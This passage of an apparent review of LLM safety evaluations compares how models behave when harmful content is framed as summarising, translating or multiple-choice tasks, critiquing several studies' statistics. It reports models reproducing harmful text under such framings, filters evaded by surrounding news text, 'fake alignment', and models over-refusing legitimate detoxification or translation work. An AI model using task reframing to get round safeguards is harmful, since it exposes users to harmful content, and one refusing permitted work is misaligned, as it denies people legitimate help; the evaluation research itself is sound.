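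The matched result is still not a general finding about language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B accounted for most of the gap, GPT-5.4 showed no statistically significant increase, and Qwen3 32B showed no increase at all. A language model screened the pairs, but no person checked them. The stakes may also have been higher in the safety scenarios, which might justify requiring stronger evidence before a model abandons a cautious action.

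### Freezing the design

Before the main run, the evaluator should try the whole procedure on a few items that will not appear in the final test, to find unclear instructions, missing options and answers cut off by the length limit. The evaluator then saves a dated copy of the items, wordings, option orders, model versions, settings and scoring rule, along with the main comparison and the reasons for excluding an answer. Publishing this plan in advance (preregistration) lets readers check that the evaluator did not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

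Gringras preregistered the main part of the study. The main results then prompted a comparison of multiple-choice and open questions. Gringras did not preregister this comparison, but fixed its design before collecting its data and labelled it exploratory. This seems the right way to handle an idea that arises midway through a project.

A frozen design can still contain mistakes. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but later realised that they tested only factual knowledge about AI. Gringras kept them as a control and added a real sycophancy test through an addendum. A configuration error also limited all answers to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for models running inside scaffolds. Gringras listed the token limit in a table of deviations comparing the registered plan with what was done. Evaluators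 who change a frozen design should keep a similar record, giving the date and reason for each change and whether any results were already known.

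## Replacing direct answers with summarising, translating or classifying

When Gugg and colleagues replaced direct answering with summarising, scores on three benchmarks mostly got worse, while HarmBench scores improved. Much of this difference comes from what each benchmark counts as harm.

### Four benchmarks and one summarising prompt

Gugg and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, all of which were already old when the results appeared in May 2026. They used all 939 Do-Not-Answer instructions but only part of the other benchmarks: the 200 plain requests from HarmBench, 6,541 statements from a cleaned-up version of ToxiGen, and 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each benchmark had its own classifier, which scored both the direct answers and the summaries.

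The table shows the results for harmful items, with the rate for direct answers first and the rate for summaries second.

| Model | Do-Not-Answer, refusals | ToxiGen, toxic answers | RealToxicityPrompts, toxic answers | HarmBench, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 96.6% → 77.4% | 0.0% → 2.4% | 5.9% → 3.6% | 3.5% → 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.0% → 37.5% | 1.5% → 29.0% | 3.2% → 18.1% | 39.0% → 25.0% |
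| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.9% → 41.0% | 1.4% → 34.3% | 5.9% → 24.4% | 89.0% → 13.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 97.6% → 55.3% | 0.0% → 19.8% | 0.5% → 17.6% | 17.5% → 11.5% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 97.0% → 65.5% | 0.8% → 28.5% | 3.2% → 21.3% | 31.5% → 29.5% |

All five models refused fewer Do-Not-Answer instructions and gave more toxic answers to ToxiGen's hateful statements. Four of the five also gave more toxic answers on RealToxicityPrompts. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell for every model, but by 6 points or less for Llama 2, Qwen2 and DeepSeek.

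The results for harmless items from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts hardly changed. At most 1.2% of any model's summaries of these items were labelled toxic.

### What a faithful summary would score

The summarising prompt instructed the models to capture the core intent of the input and not to carry it out. It also banned rephrasing, which is odd in a summarising task. Because ToxiGen's items are short statements, a model that follows the prompt literally can do little except copy them.

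The prompt alone could produce opposite results on two safety benchmarks. A model that followed it perfectly but had no sense of what is harmful would get the worst possible score on Do-Not-Answer, because it would never refuse, and a perfect score on HarmBench, because it would never fulfil a harmful request.

| Benchmark | What counts as harm | Harm rate for a perfect summariser | Harm rate for the five models |
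|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | Anything except a refusal | 100% | 22.6% to 62.5% |
| HarmBench | Fulfilling the request | 0% | 2.0% to 29.5% |
| ToxiGen, hateful statements | Toxic text | The same as for the statements themselves | 2.4% to 34.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic openings | Toxic text | Roughly 50% | 3.6% to 24.4% |

The 50% figure is an estimate. The openings originally scored as toxic on Perspective, but by 2023 changes to Perspective had roughly halved the number that did. Copying every opening word for word would therefore produce a toxic label about half the time.

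The prompt can explain why scores improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. Mistral fulfilled 178 of HarmBench's 200 requests when it answered directly and 26 when it was told to summarise. The drop does not necessarily mean that Mistral had become better at recognising harmful requests, and the same instruction made it look much worse on ToxiGen.

But the prompt doesn't explain why the models responded so differently to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on Do-Not-Answer fell by 54.5 percentage points, while Llama 2's fell by only 19.2. The toxicity rates on RealToxicityPrompts are also well below what copying the openings would produce, so the models probably refused or softened some of them.

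On HarmBench, the classifier labelled DeepSeek as fulfilling 63 of the 200 requests when answering directly and 59 when summarising. If those labels are right, DeepSeek carried out more than a quarter of the harmful requests when summarising, even though the prompt told it not to. That would be a failure whether or not a summary can count as harm. But the classifier may have mistaken detailed summaries for compliance, and checking this would require reading the 59 answers.

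Gugg and colleagues call the change under summarising alarming because many companies use models to summarise text. Their toxicity results support a warning that these models often pass on hateful content, but are weaker evidence that summarising disabled the models' safeguards. Running each classifier on the original items, as an extra control, would show how much of the toxicity was already in the input.

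### Results that don't agree

Gugg and colleagues also report a paired odds ratio for each model. They divide the number of items that changed from harmful to harmless by the number that changed the other way, so a ratio below 1 means that summarising produced more harmful labels. For the toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts, they give ratios between 0.03 and 0.26 and say that only Llama 2's confidence interval includes 1.

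This cannot be right if the rates in the paper's results table are correct. Llama 2's toxicity rate fell from 5.9% to 3.6%, which requires a ratio above 1. The margins of error imply about 220 toxic openings, so the number of toxic answers fell from about 13 to 8. The difference is too small to show that summarising made Llama 2 safer, but it contradicts the claim that toxicity rose.

The HarmBench ratios also only partly match the table. Mistral's ratio of 39.0 fits its rates exactly if 156 requests changed from harmful to harmless and 4 changed the other way. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, no whole numbers of requests give both the reported ratio of 18.0 and the fall from 78 successful attacks to 50. The ratios and the table may come from slightly different sets of answers.

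The sample sizes also seem to differ. Judging by the margins of error, Qwen2 and DeepSeek summarised around 400 of ToxiGen's hateful statements, while the other three models summarised more than 2,000. None of this casts doubt on the large changes, such as Mistral's rise from 1.4% to 34.3%, but readers should be cautious about the small ones.

### Eight tasks on the same documents

In 2023, Fu and colleagues compared eight tasks on harmful documents, mainly using two versions of Llama 2. They collected the documents by using automated attacks to make two models answer AdvBench's 520 harmful queries repeatedly. After removing repetitive and non-English answers, they had 6,985 documents.

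They measured how often a model processed a document, meaning that its answer did not begin with one of a set of stock refusal phrases. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on two sets of 1,000 documents. One is a selection of their own documents on varied topics, and the other contains the longest unsafe answers from the existing BeaverTails dataset.

| Task | Varied topics | BeaverTails |
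|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 31.6% | 34.4% |
| Correcting capital letters | 24.3% | 30.1% |
| Judging sentiment | 19.2% | 34.9% |
| No instruction, document only | 17.2% | 32.1% |
| Classifying the topic | 17.0% | 22.7% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Answering a question about the document | 10.2% | 30.4% |
| Translating into Chinese | 10.1% | 7.7% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 processes documents most often when summarising and least often when translating. The figures broadly support this, although the rate is slightly higher for judging sentiment than for summarising on BeaverTails, and the rates for translating and question answering are almost equal on the varied topics.

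The gap between summaries and translations has different origins in the two sets, but seeing this requires a comparison with the documents that had no instruction. On the varied topics, asking for a summary nearly doubled the processing rate, from 17.2% without an instruction to 31.6%. On BeaverTails, asking for a summary made little difference, but asking for a translation cut the rate from 32.1% to 7.7%.

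A model's processing rate does not by itself show whether its behaviour is good or bad. Classifying a document's topic only requires naming a category, which repeats nothing harmful, yet on the varied topics Llama 2 refused to do this far more often than it refused to summarise. Fu and colleagues also scored how harmful the outputs were and found no strong link with how often the model refused. Sentiment judgements were among the least harmful outputs, while summaries, translations and texts with corrected capitals were the most harmful because they kept more of the source.

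The translation result has two weaknesses. Searching for stock phrases may miss refusals written in Chinese, in which case the true processing rate would be even lower than reported. Fu and colleagues also tested only harmful documents, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 refused because the text was harmful or because it was asked to translate into Chinese.

They repeated the comparison on a larger model, Gemini Pro, with 100 documents. The model processed 28 of them when asked to summarise and 4 when asked to translate. They also found that tasks performed earlier in a conversation affect how a model handles later ones, so evaluators should start a new conversation for each item.

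### Newer models translate more

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had a model without safety restrictions write texts in ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence. They kept the 1,357 texts that OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, labelled harmful. Each model received every text with nine instructions, from translating it into Chinese to writing a story based on it.

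In Chu and colleagues' experiment, an average of 51.2% of the translations were harmful across the models, compared with 40.0% of the summaries and 31.9% of the polished texts. A summary can leave out the worst parts of a text, which a translation would keep. Qwen3 produced harmful translations for 95.6% of the texts and Gemini 3 Pro for 61.4%. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, however, translation was the task Llama 2 processed least. The two results are compatible because Fu and colleagues counted answers that were not refusals, while Chu and colleagues counted harmful outputs.

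These percentages depend heavily on the scorer. The Moderation API selected the texts and then judged the outputs, so a model that copied every text would score 100%. A high rate mostly shows that the model did the task faithfully. The API also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on about 81% of a sample of 600 answers.

GPT-5.2's average rate over the nine tasks was 35.5%, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 is less safe in this setting. But OpenAI's rules allow models to translate, summarise and polish text that the user supplies, so some of the increase may be intended.

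Other tasks required new material, which that permission does not cover. When extending the text, GPT-5.2 produced harmful outputs 35.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. For suggesting ways to spread the content to the public, the rates were 17.9% and 5.1%. These increases are more worrying, although the API might also flag an output that repeated the original and added only harmless sentences.

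The kind of content mattered as much as the task. On average, a text containing graphic violence led to harmful outputs in 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful text. An evaluator who tests summarising only on hateful texts could therefore underestimate how often a model reproduces other harmful material.

Chu and colleagues also varied the instruction and the surrounding text in a smaller experiment with 94 hateful texts and human labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all of them when simply asked to. Adding an instruction to check the text for safety first reduced its rate of harmful translations to 27.7%, and the rates of the other five models to below 5%. One added sentence can thus change the result more than switching the task from translating to summarising.

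Repeating the same harmful text to make the input longer had little effect on most models, but mixing it with harmless text had more. GPT-4 Turbo processed the input 32 percentage points more often when a tenth of it was harmful than when all of it was. Long documents often contain a smaller proportion of harmful material, which may partly explain the finding that models process them more readily.

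The surrounding text also affected the separate filters that companies use to screen inputs. Without surrounding news passages, at most 5.3% of the 94 texts led to a harmful translation when a filter was used. When Chu and colleagues placed the texts among ordinary news passages, the rate for GPT-5.2 rose from zero to 95.7% with the Llama Guard 2 filter, but only from zero to 5.3% with the Moderation API. A result for a model alone may therefore be of little use for judging a product that includes a filter, and evaluators should report whether they tested the model alone or the product with its filter.

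Chu and colleagues didn't ask the models to answer equivalent harmful requests directly, so their results show how often current models reproduce harmful text, but not whether the same models would have behaved more safely in that task.

### Tasks where refusing is the mistake

Some transformation tasks are meant to reduce harm. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful and offensive posts while keeping the meaning. Both sides of the dispute over harmful text could accept such a rewrite, so a refusal is an error.

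The models refused between about 3% and 32% of the time. Im and colleagues counted answers that completed the task but added moral advice as refusals, so the share of outright refusals is probably lower. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, had the lowest rate on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%), even though the instruction was the same. If an evaluator had used one dataset for rewriting and the other for translating, the difference could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the task.

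Refusals can also make moderation tools less reliable. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates posts into English before checking them for toxicity. Llama 3 refused to translate some toxic posts, so the toxicity classifier never received them. A model trained specifically for translation refused less often in every language tested.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined refusals of legitimate tasks by Llama 3.1 8B. Their sample contains 28 refusals to translate and 20 refusals to judge sentiment, but none to decode a cipher or answer questions from retrieved documents. Because the dataset was built to study refusals, these counts do not give the refusal rate for each task. The cipher and document tasks also used different texts. In a larger set of 3,725 prompts covering twelve tasks, Maskey and colleagues report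 that the model treated identical text differently depending on the task.

### Fewer refusals or worse judgement

When a new task makes a model refuse less, the model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have become less willing to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They use two measures:

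$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 97% of unsafe requests and 25% of safe ones, giving a *d*′ of about 2.56 and a *c* of −0.60. Under a new instruction, it refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Its *d*′ is still about 2.56, but *c* has risen to 0. The model fulfils more unsafe requests because it has become less cautious, while its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones is unchanged.

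Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the benchmark requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the instructions given before the user's message. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of prompt. One kind instructed the model to classify or transform the text without following it, much like Gugg and colleagues' summarising prompt.

Across all the prompts, the models' willingness to refuse, measured by *c*, changed more than their ability to separate safe from unsafe requests, measured by *d*′. The average *c* was 0.302 when the prompt emphasised refusing and 0.553 when it emphasised answering, and *c* changed in the same direction for all 13 models. The average *d*′ changed less consistently. For example, it was 2.46 with prompts that emphasised answering and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to rely on evidence.

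The fall in refusals on Do-Not-Answer could be a similar change in willingness. Gugg and colleagues' results do not show whether it is, because Do-Not-Answer contains only requests that a model should decline. An evaluator would need to count refusals on matching harmless requests in both tasks and calculate *d*′ and *c* for each task. Even then, both calculations would treat refusing an unsafe item as correct, which is doubtful when the task is to summarise it.

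Gupta and Tanwisuth's scoring has a related limitation, because a faithful translation and a harmful direct answer could both count as compliance. They gave their judge model only the answer, which it sorted into one of six types, such as refusal, compliance or a request for clarification. None of the types was specific to transforming a text. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 answers from the newest models.

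GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest. No published experiment appears to have tested models this recent on a large set of harmful items presented both as direct requests and as text to summarise, translate or classify. The available figures comparing the two formats come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and small open models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are the most recent models with detailed results for transformation tasks, but those results have no direct-answer baseline.

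## Replacing open answers with multiple choice or safety judgements

In multiple-choice and safety-judgement tests, a model assesses replies that someone else has written. In two studies, many older models that almost never answered harmful requests did badly on these tests, even though recognising a safe reply seems easier than writing one. How much these results reveal about the models' safety depends on how the researchers designed the questions and what they counted as a pass.

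### Safe answers but unsafe choices

In 2023, Wang, Teng and colleagues found that models averaged about 95% on existing open-ended safety tests but only 78% on existing multiple-choice ones. Because the two kinds of test asked different questions, the researchers wrote 75 new questions for *Fake Alignment*, 15 each on fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue, and put them to 14 models in both formats. The multiple-choice version offered one safe reply and one harmful one. GPT-4 labelled the open answers, and its labels matched human labels on about 92% of a sample.

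All 14 models gave safe open answers to at least 85% of the questions, with an average of 94.7%. Their average multiple-choice score was 50.9%. MOSS-SFT, an open model whose safety training consisted only of imitating example answers, had the lowest multiple-choice score, 10.67%, but scored 94.67% on open questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 96% on multiple choice and 100% on open questions.

Wang, Teng and colleagues call this pattern fake alignment. They argue that the weaker models have memorised how a refusal sounds without learning what makes a reply unsafe, and they support this with a small fine-tuning experiment.

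*SG-Bench* followed in 2024 with a larger set of 1,442 harmful queries from four existing datasets, and added safety judgements. Each of the 13 models tested answered the queries directly, chose between a refusal and a harmful reply, and labelled each reply separately as safe or unsafe. The safety classifier Llama Guard scored the direct answers, and a text search checked the choices and labels against an answer key. The table shows the failure rates for eight of the models.

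| Model | Direct answer | Multiple choice | Safety judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00% | 4.30% | 7.66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00% | 6.45% | 15.11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00% | 20.53% | 10.64% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.70% | 15.39% | 40.43% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.39% | 9.36% | 50.06% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.42% | 31.62% | 32.25% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.28% | 56.24% | 26.66% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.08% | 66.08% | 42.96% |

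The columns are not on the same scale, because a model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero on direct answers, while random guessing gives 50% on the other two tasks. The direct rates may also be slightly too low, since Llama Guard flagged the fewest failures for all six models the researchers checked when comparing four scorers on answers to jailbreak prompts.

The same model often performed quite differently on multiple choice and safety judgements. ChatGLM3 usually chose the refusal over the harmful reply, but its safety labels were no better than guesses. Llama 2 7B was much better at judging safety than at multiple choice. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between failure rates on the two tasks was only about 0.43, so an evaluator should not substitute one task for the other.

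Results for the same task can also vary between benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 4% of the multiple-choice questions in *Fake Alignment* and 20.53% in *SG-Bench*. It had written safe replies for both benchmarks, which may have given it an advantage.

### Two consistency scores

Wang, Teng and colleagues combined their two formats in two scores. The Consistency Score (CS) is the share of questions on which a model gets the same result in both formats. The Consistent Safety Score (CSS) counts only the questions it passes in both:

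$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{n_{\text{both}}+n_{\text{neither}}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{CSS}=\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{N}$$

Out of *N* questions, the model passes *n*_both in both formats and *n*_neither in neither.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions in both formats, 30 only as open questions, 4 only as multiple choice, and 6 in neither format. Its CS is 66% and its CSS is 60%. A model that fails every question in both formats has a CS of 100% and a CSS of 0%, so reports should always give the CSS alongside the CS.

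The researchers present the CSS as a more credible estimate of how well aligned a model is. But the CSS cannot exceed the lower of the two format scores, which was almost always the multiple-choice score. Baichuan2 13B passed every open question and 45.3% of the multiple-choice questions, so its CS and CSS are both 45.3%. For such a model, the CSS is just the multiple-choice score, including any errors unrelated to safety.

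### Allowing for skill at multiple choice

Wang, Teng and colleagues included 100 science questions as a control because some models may be bad at multiple choice. On average, the models scored 5.3 points higher on the open version of these questions, and the researchers concluded that the format made almost no difference to capability.

That average hides large differences in both directions. Vicuna 7B did 24 points better with open science questions, while InternLM 7B did 18 points better with multiple choice. It is therefore more informative to make the correction separately for each model, by subtracting its science gap from its safety gap:

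$$G=(O_{\text{safety}}-M_{\text{safety}})-(O_{\text{science}}-M_{\text{science}})$$

*O* and *M* are the model's scores on the open and multiple-choice versions. A positive *G* means that switching to multiple choice lowers the model's score more on safety questions than on science questions.

| Model | Safety, open → choice | Safety gap | Science, open → choice | Science gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
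| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% → 96% | 4.0 | 95% → 90% | 5 | −1.0 |
| Vicuna 33B | 85.3% → 57.3% | 28.0 | 91% → 79% | 12 | 16.0 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 100% → 45.3% | 54.7 | 84% → 66% | 18 | 36.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 89.3% → 25.3% | 64.0 | 85% → 61% | 24 | 40.0 |
| InternLM 7B | 92% → 57.3% | 34.7 | 60% → 78% | −18 | 52.7 |
| MOSS-SFT | 94.7% → 10.7% | 84.0 | 58% → 52% | 6 | 78.0 |

The correction removes GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap and about a third of Baichuan2 13B's, but makes InternLM 7B's larger. The average gap across all 14 models falls from 43.8 points to 38.5. The figures for single models are rough because the tests were small. If the four scores behind Baichuan2 13B's result are treated as independent samples, its corrected gap could be about 16 points higher or lower.

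### A stricter rule for the safety questions

The correction assumes the science and safety questions were equally strict, but they probably weren't. A model passed a safety question only if it chose the safe reply in both option orders. Wang, Teng and colleagues don't describe such a rule for the science questions, which also had four options instead of two.

If the science questions needed only one correct choice, we can calculate how much the stricter rule for safety questions could matter. A model fails a safety question if it goes wrong in at least one order. Its average score for a single order would therefore be between its reported score *M*, if all its failures occurred in both orders, and (100 + *M*)/2, if they all occurred in just one.

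For Baichuan2 13B, the single-order score is therefore between 45.3% and 72.7%. At the upper end, its safety gap shrinks to 27.3 points and its corrected gap to 9.3, a quarter of the original figure. The same calculation reduces the average corrected gap for the 14 models from 38.5 points to about 14. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude and Vicuna 33B then have no gap, but the other 11 models still do, and MOSS-SFT's is 33 points.

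The stricter rule could explain more than half of the average gap, but not all of it. The results are strong evidence that most of these models handled the safety questions worse in multiple choice, but how much worse is uncertain.

Three models, MOSS-SFT, ChatGLM2 6B and Baichuan2 7B, scored below the 25% expected from random guessing under the two-order rule. Their failures must have had a systematic cause, such as favouring one position, preferring harmful replies or failing to give a usable choice. These causes have different implications for safety, but the pass rate does not distinguish between them.

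An evaluator can tell them apart by reporting how often the model chooses the safe reply in both option orders, in only one and in neither, and how often it gives no usable choice. The science questions should have the same number of options and the same pass rule as the safety questions.

### Failures that are not unsafe choices

*SG-Bench* reports how many multiple-choice failures were refusals to choose. For Llama 2 13B, refusals made up 13.87 points of its 31.62% failure rate, or 44% of its failures. They made up about 6% of failures for Llama 2 7B and only 1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that declines to pick either reply has not followed the instruction, but it has not endorsed the harmful reply. If only wrong choices are counted, Llama 2 13B has a failure rate of 17.75%, lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 20.33%, although its overall failure rate is much higher.

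The wording of the question can also mislead a model. In its standard prompt, *Fake Alignment* asked models to act as an impartial judge and choose the "better" answer, which could reasonably mean the more helpful one. In a second version, the researchers first asked whether each reply was safe, then which was "safer". The average score rose from 50.9% to 57.9%, and Baichuan2 7B's from 20% to 46.7%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 96% to 84%. The second version both changed the criterion and added a reasoning step, so the results do not show which change affected the scores.

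*SG-Bench* instructed the models to prioritise harmlessness, which makes the criterion clearer. Of the 13 models, 11 did worse when asked to reason before choosing. Adding three worked examples cut Llama 3 8B's multiple-choice failure rate from 66.1% to 23.4% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 6.5% to 24.7%. Three examples are more likely to have shown Llama 3 how to do the task than to have taught it what counts as harmful. If so, its original score greatly understated its ability to recognise a harmful reply.

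### What the options give away

Position effects also occur in stronger models and on questions unrelated to safety. Gringras cites research in which reordering the options alone changed accuracy by 13% to 75% across a range of benchmarks. In *SG-Bench*'s sample prompt, the refusal comes first, and if every question used that order, a model that always chose the first option would appear perfectly safe.

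The content of the options can also help a model that doesn't know the answer. The standard multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, originally paired each correct answer with four or five wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers paraphrased each other, so a model could do better than chance by avoiding options that resembled one another. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains this problem and offers a replacement with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, similar in length and format where possible.

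They found that scores on the two versions were highly correlated and that nearly all models did better on the new one. They conclude that models were probably not exploiting the paraphrases much, since losing a useful clue should have lowered their scores. This argument is only moderately convincing, because cutting the options from five or six to two raises the score expected from guessing from under 20% to 50%, which could easily hide the effect of losing a clue. The creators still recommend the new version, because later models may be better at spotting such patterns.

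*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* points to the related problem that models may succeed by choosing the least incorrect option. In a safety test, a model could reject a blatantly harmful reply but still write a subtly harmful one when given no options to choose from. Making the unsafe options less obvious would help, but people would then have to check that each question still had a clear answer.

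The set of options also determines whether refusing is possible. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that when every option was harmful, many complied with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding a refusal option largely restored safe behaviour in several of the more capable models.

### The effect of asking for a single letter

Evaluators usually tell models to reply with only a letter, which makes scoring easy but leaves no room for a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of this instruction from the effect of offering answer options. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and created open versions by removing the options and rewording the questions where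 necessary.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, answered each open question eight or ten times. Llama refused in about 10% of its open answers and Qwen in about 1%. In multiple choice, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open attempts.

The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple choice. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals did. The probability was about 50% when the prompt contained only the question and the options, and dropped to about 5% when they added an instruction to reply with just a letter. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and it didn't matter whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

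Adding the options alone therefore left much of the tendency to refuse in place, while requiring a letter as the answer removed most of it. An evaluator can test for the same effect by running the multiple-choice questions twice, once with the usual instruction and once letting the model respond freely, and then extracting its choice or refusal from the free response.

A high score on WMDP indicates dangerous knowledge, because the correct option is the hazardous fact rather than the safe reply, as it is in *Fake Alignment* and *SG-Bench*. How often a model refused a question in open form had no statistically significant correlation with whether it chose the correct option. A WMDP score can therefore measure what a model knows, but not whether it would give that information to a user who asked.

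### Newer models and other kinds of safety

The 2023 and 2024 models are outdated, but Gringras compared the formats on five models from early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. The 220 matched items contained no direct requests for harmful help. Sixty come from BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes when answering questions about a short passage. Thirty come from TruthfulQA and 70 test sycophancy. The remaining 60 are the control questions, some from MMLU and others on facts about AI.

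Each model answered every item in both formats, directly and through a scaffold that combined several answers. The scaffold barely changed the overall scores. The table, from the October 2026 version of the study, combines the direct and scaffolded results.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
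| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models again looked safer when they wrote their own answers, but the differences on bias and truthfulness were far smaller than those in *Fake Alignment*. The two studies tested different kinds of safety, so the smaller differences don't show that newer models have become more consistent.

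For sycophancy, the format also changed which model came first. These are the shares of answers in which each model resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

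GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on one test and Opus 4.6 on the other. Gringras suggests that a model may choose the option that agrees with the user because it is listed, whereas in the open format the model has to produce its own answer, but the experiment did not test this. Open answers that agreed with the user were about as long as those that did not, so answer length does not explain the higher scores.

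On BBQ, all five models scored at least 97.5% in the open format, so it barely distinguished between them. About four-fifths of the gap between the formats came from the 28 questions whose passage contains the answer. On those, accuracy was 91.1% with multiple choice and 99.3% without. In some of the multiple-choice errors, the model may have chosen "unknown" when the passage named the right person, which would indicate excessive caution rather than prejudice.

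Models may also score higher on open questions because they can avoid making a choice. In a small follow-up, Gringras gave GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ten BBQ questions each and told them to name a person. The judge model rated 8 of GPT-5.2's answers and 4 of DeepSeek's as safe, whereas it had rated all 20 of their ordinary open answers to the same questions as safe. The sample is tiny, and Gringras picked the questions using earlier results, so this is a reason to investigate further, not a finding about either model.

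### Why the correction depends on the control

A weakness of the capability correction in Gringras's experiment is that its result depends heavily on which of the two sets of control questions is used. The corrected gap for BBQ is 5.8 points (4.8 + 1.0) with the AI facts as the control and 14 points (4.8 + 9.2) with MMLU, although both sets have correct answers and no safety content.

The MMLU correction also produces an impossible score for BBQ. It implies that the open format lowered scores by 9.2 points, and adding those points to the open BBQ score of 99.2% gives 108.4%. A format cannot lower every benchmark's score by the same number of points when some scores are already close to the maximum. Removing the options also seems unlikely to make recalling a fact and reading a short passage harder by the same amount.

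The direction of the format effect also varies. In *Fake Alignment*, the science questions were slightly easier on average in open form, whereas all five of Gringras's models did better on MMLU with multiple choice. So the correction can help identify models whose whole gap might come from the format, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but it isn't a precise measure of how much safety a model loses.

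A control also cannot fully remove differences in scoring. Gringras used a separate marking guide for each benchmark's open answers, so the judge model could have been lenient on the safety questions and strict on MMLU. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole test procedure and does not claim that the models themselves became safer.

### Whether choosing well and answering safely are one ability

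A model can pass the open-ended safety tests in *Fake Alignment* and *SG-Bench* by declining every request, since neither test includes harmless ones. To choose correctly between two replies, it must compare their content and give harm more weight than helpfulness. A model can therefore do well on the open-ended test but badly when choosing between replies.

Models can also be better at judging whether a request is harmful than at answering it safely. *SDGO* (2025) describes an experiment with 500 harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak method. Almost all the models showed a significant gap between judging and answering, and the most prominent pattern was identifying a request as harmful and then fulfilling it. A good score on safety judgements would have overstated how safely these models answer such requests.

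According to Gringras, however, *SafetyBench* found that models with better multiple-choice scores also tended to give safer answers. More thorough training could improve both abilities even if they are separate, so a correlation across models is weak evidence that a particular model that chooses well will also answer safely.

A better test would compare one model's results on each question across the two formats. If both tasks draw on the same ability, the model should tend to fail the same questions in both. *Fake Alignment* has matched questions, but models failed too few of the open versions for this test. Baichuan2 13B failed none, leaving no open failures to compare with its 41 multiple-choice failures. The test would need harder questions that models fail fairly often in both formats.

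Until someone runs such a test, it seems safest to treat the abilities as separate and to measure the one a product will use. For a chatbot, the open answers matter most, and its refusals still count if it scores poorly on multiple choice, because the user still receives them. For an agent that drafts several replies and sends the best, the choice matters as much as the drafts. A moderation system depends on safety judgements. ChatGLM3 safely declined almost every harmful request but labelled replies no better than chance, so a model like it would be useless for moderation.

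## Replacing a conversation with code or agent work

When a model works as an agent, the harm can be spread over several tool calls. An agent told to harass someone might look up the person's employer, draft a message and schedule it for every morning. Each call could look ordinary, so a scorer that checks them one at a time might pass them all.
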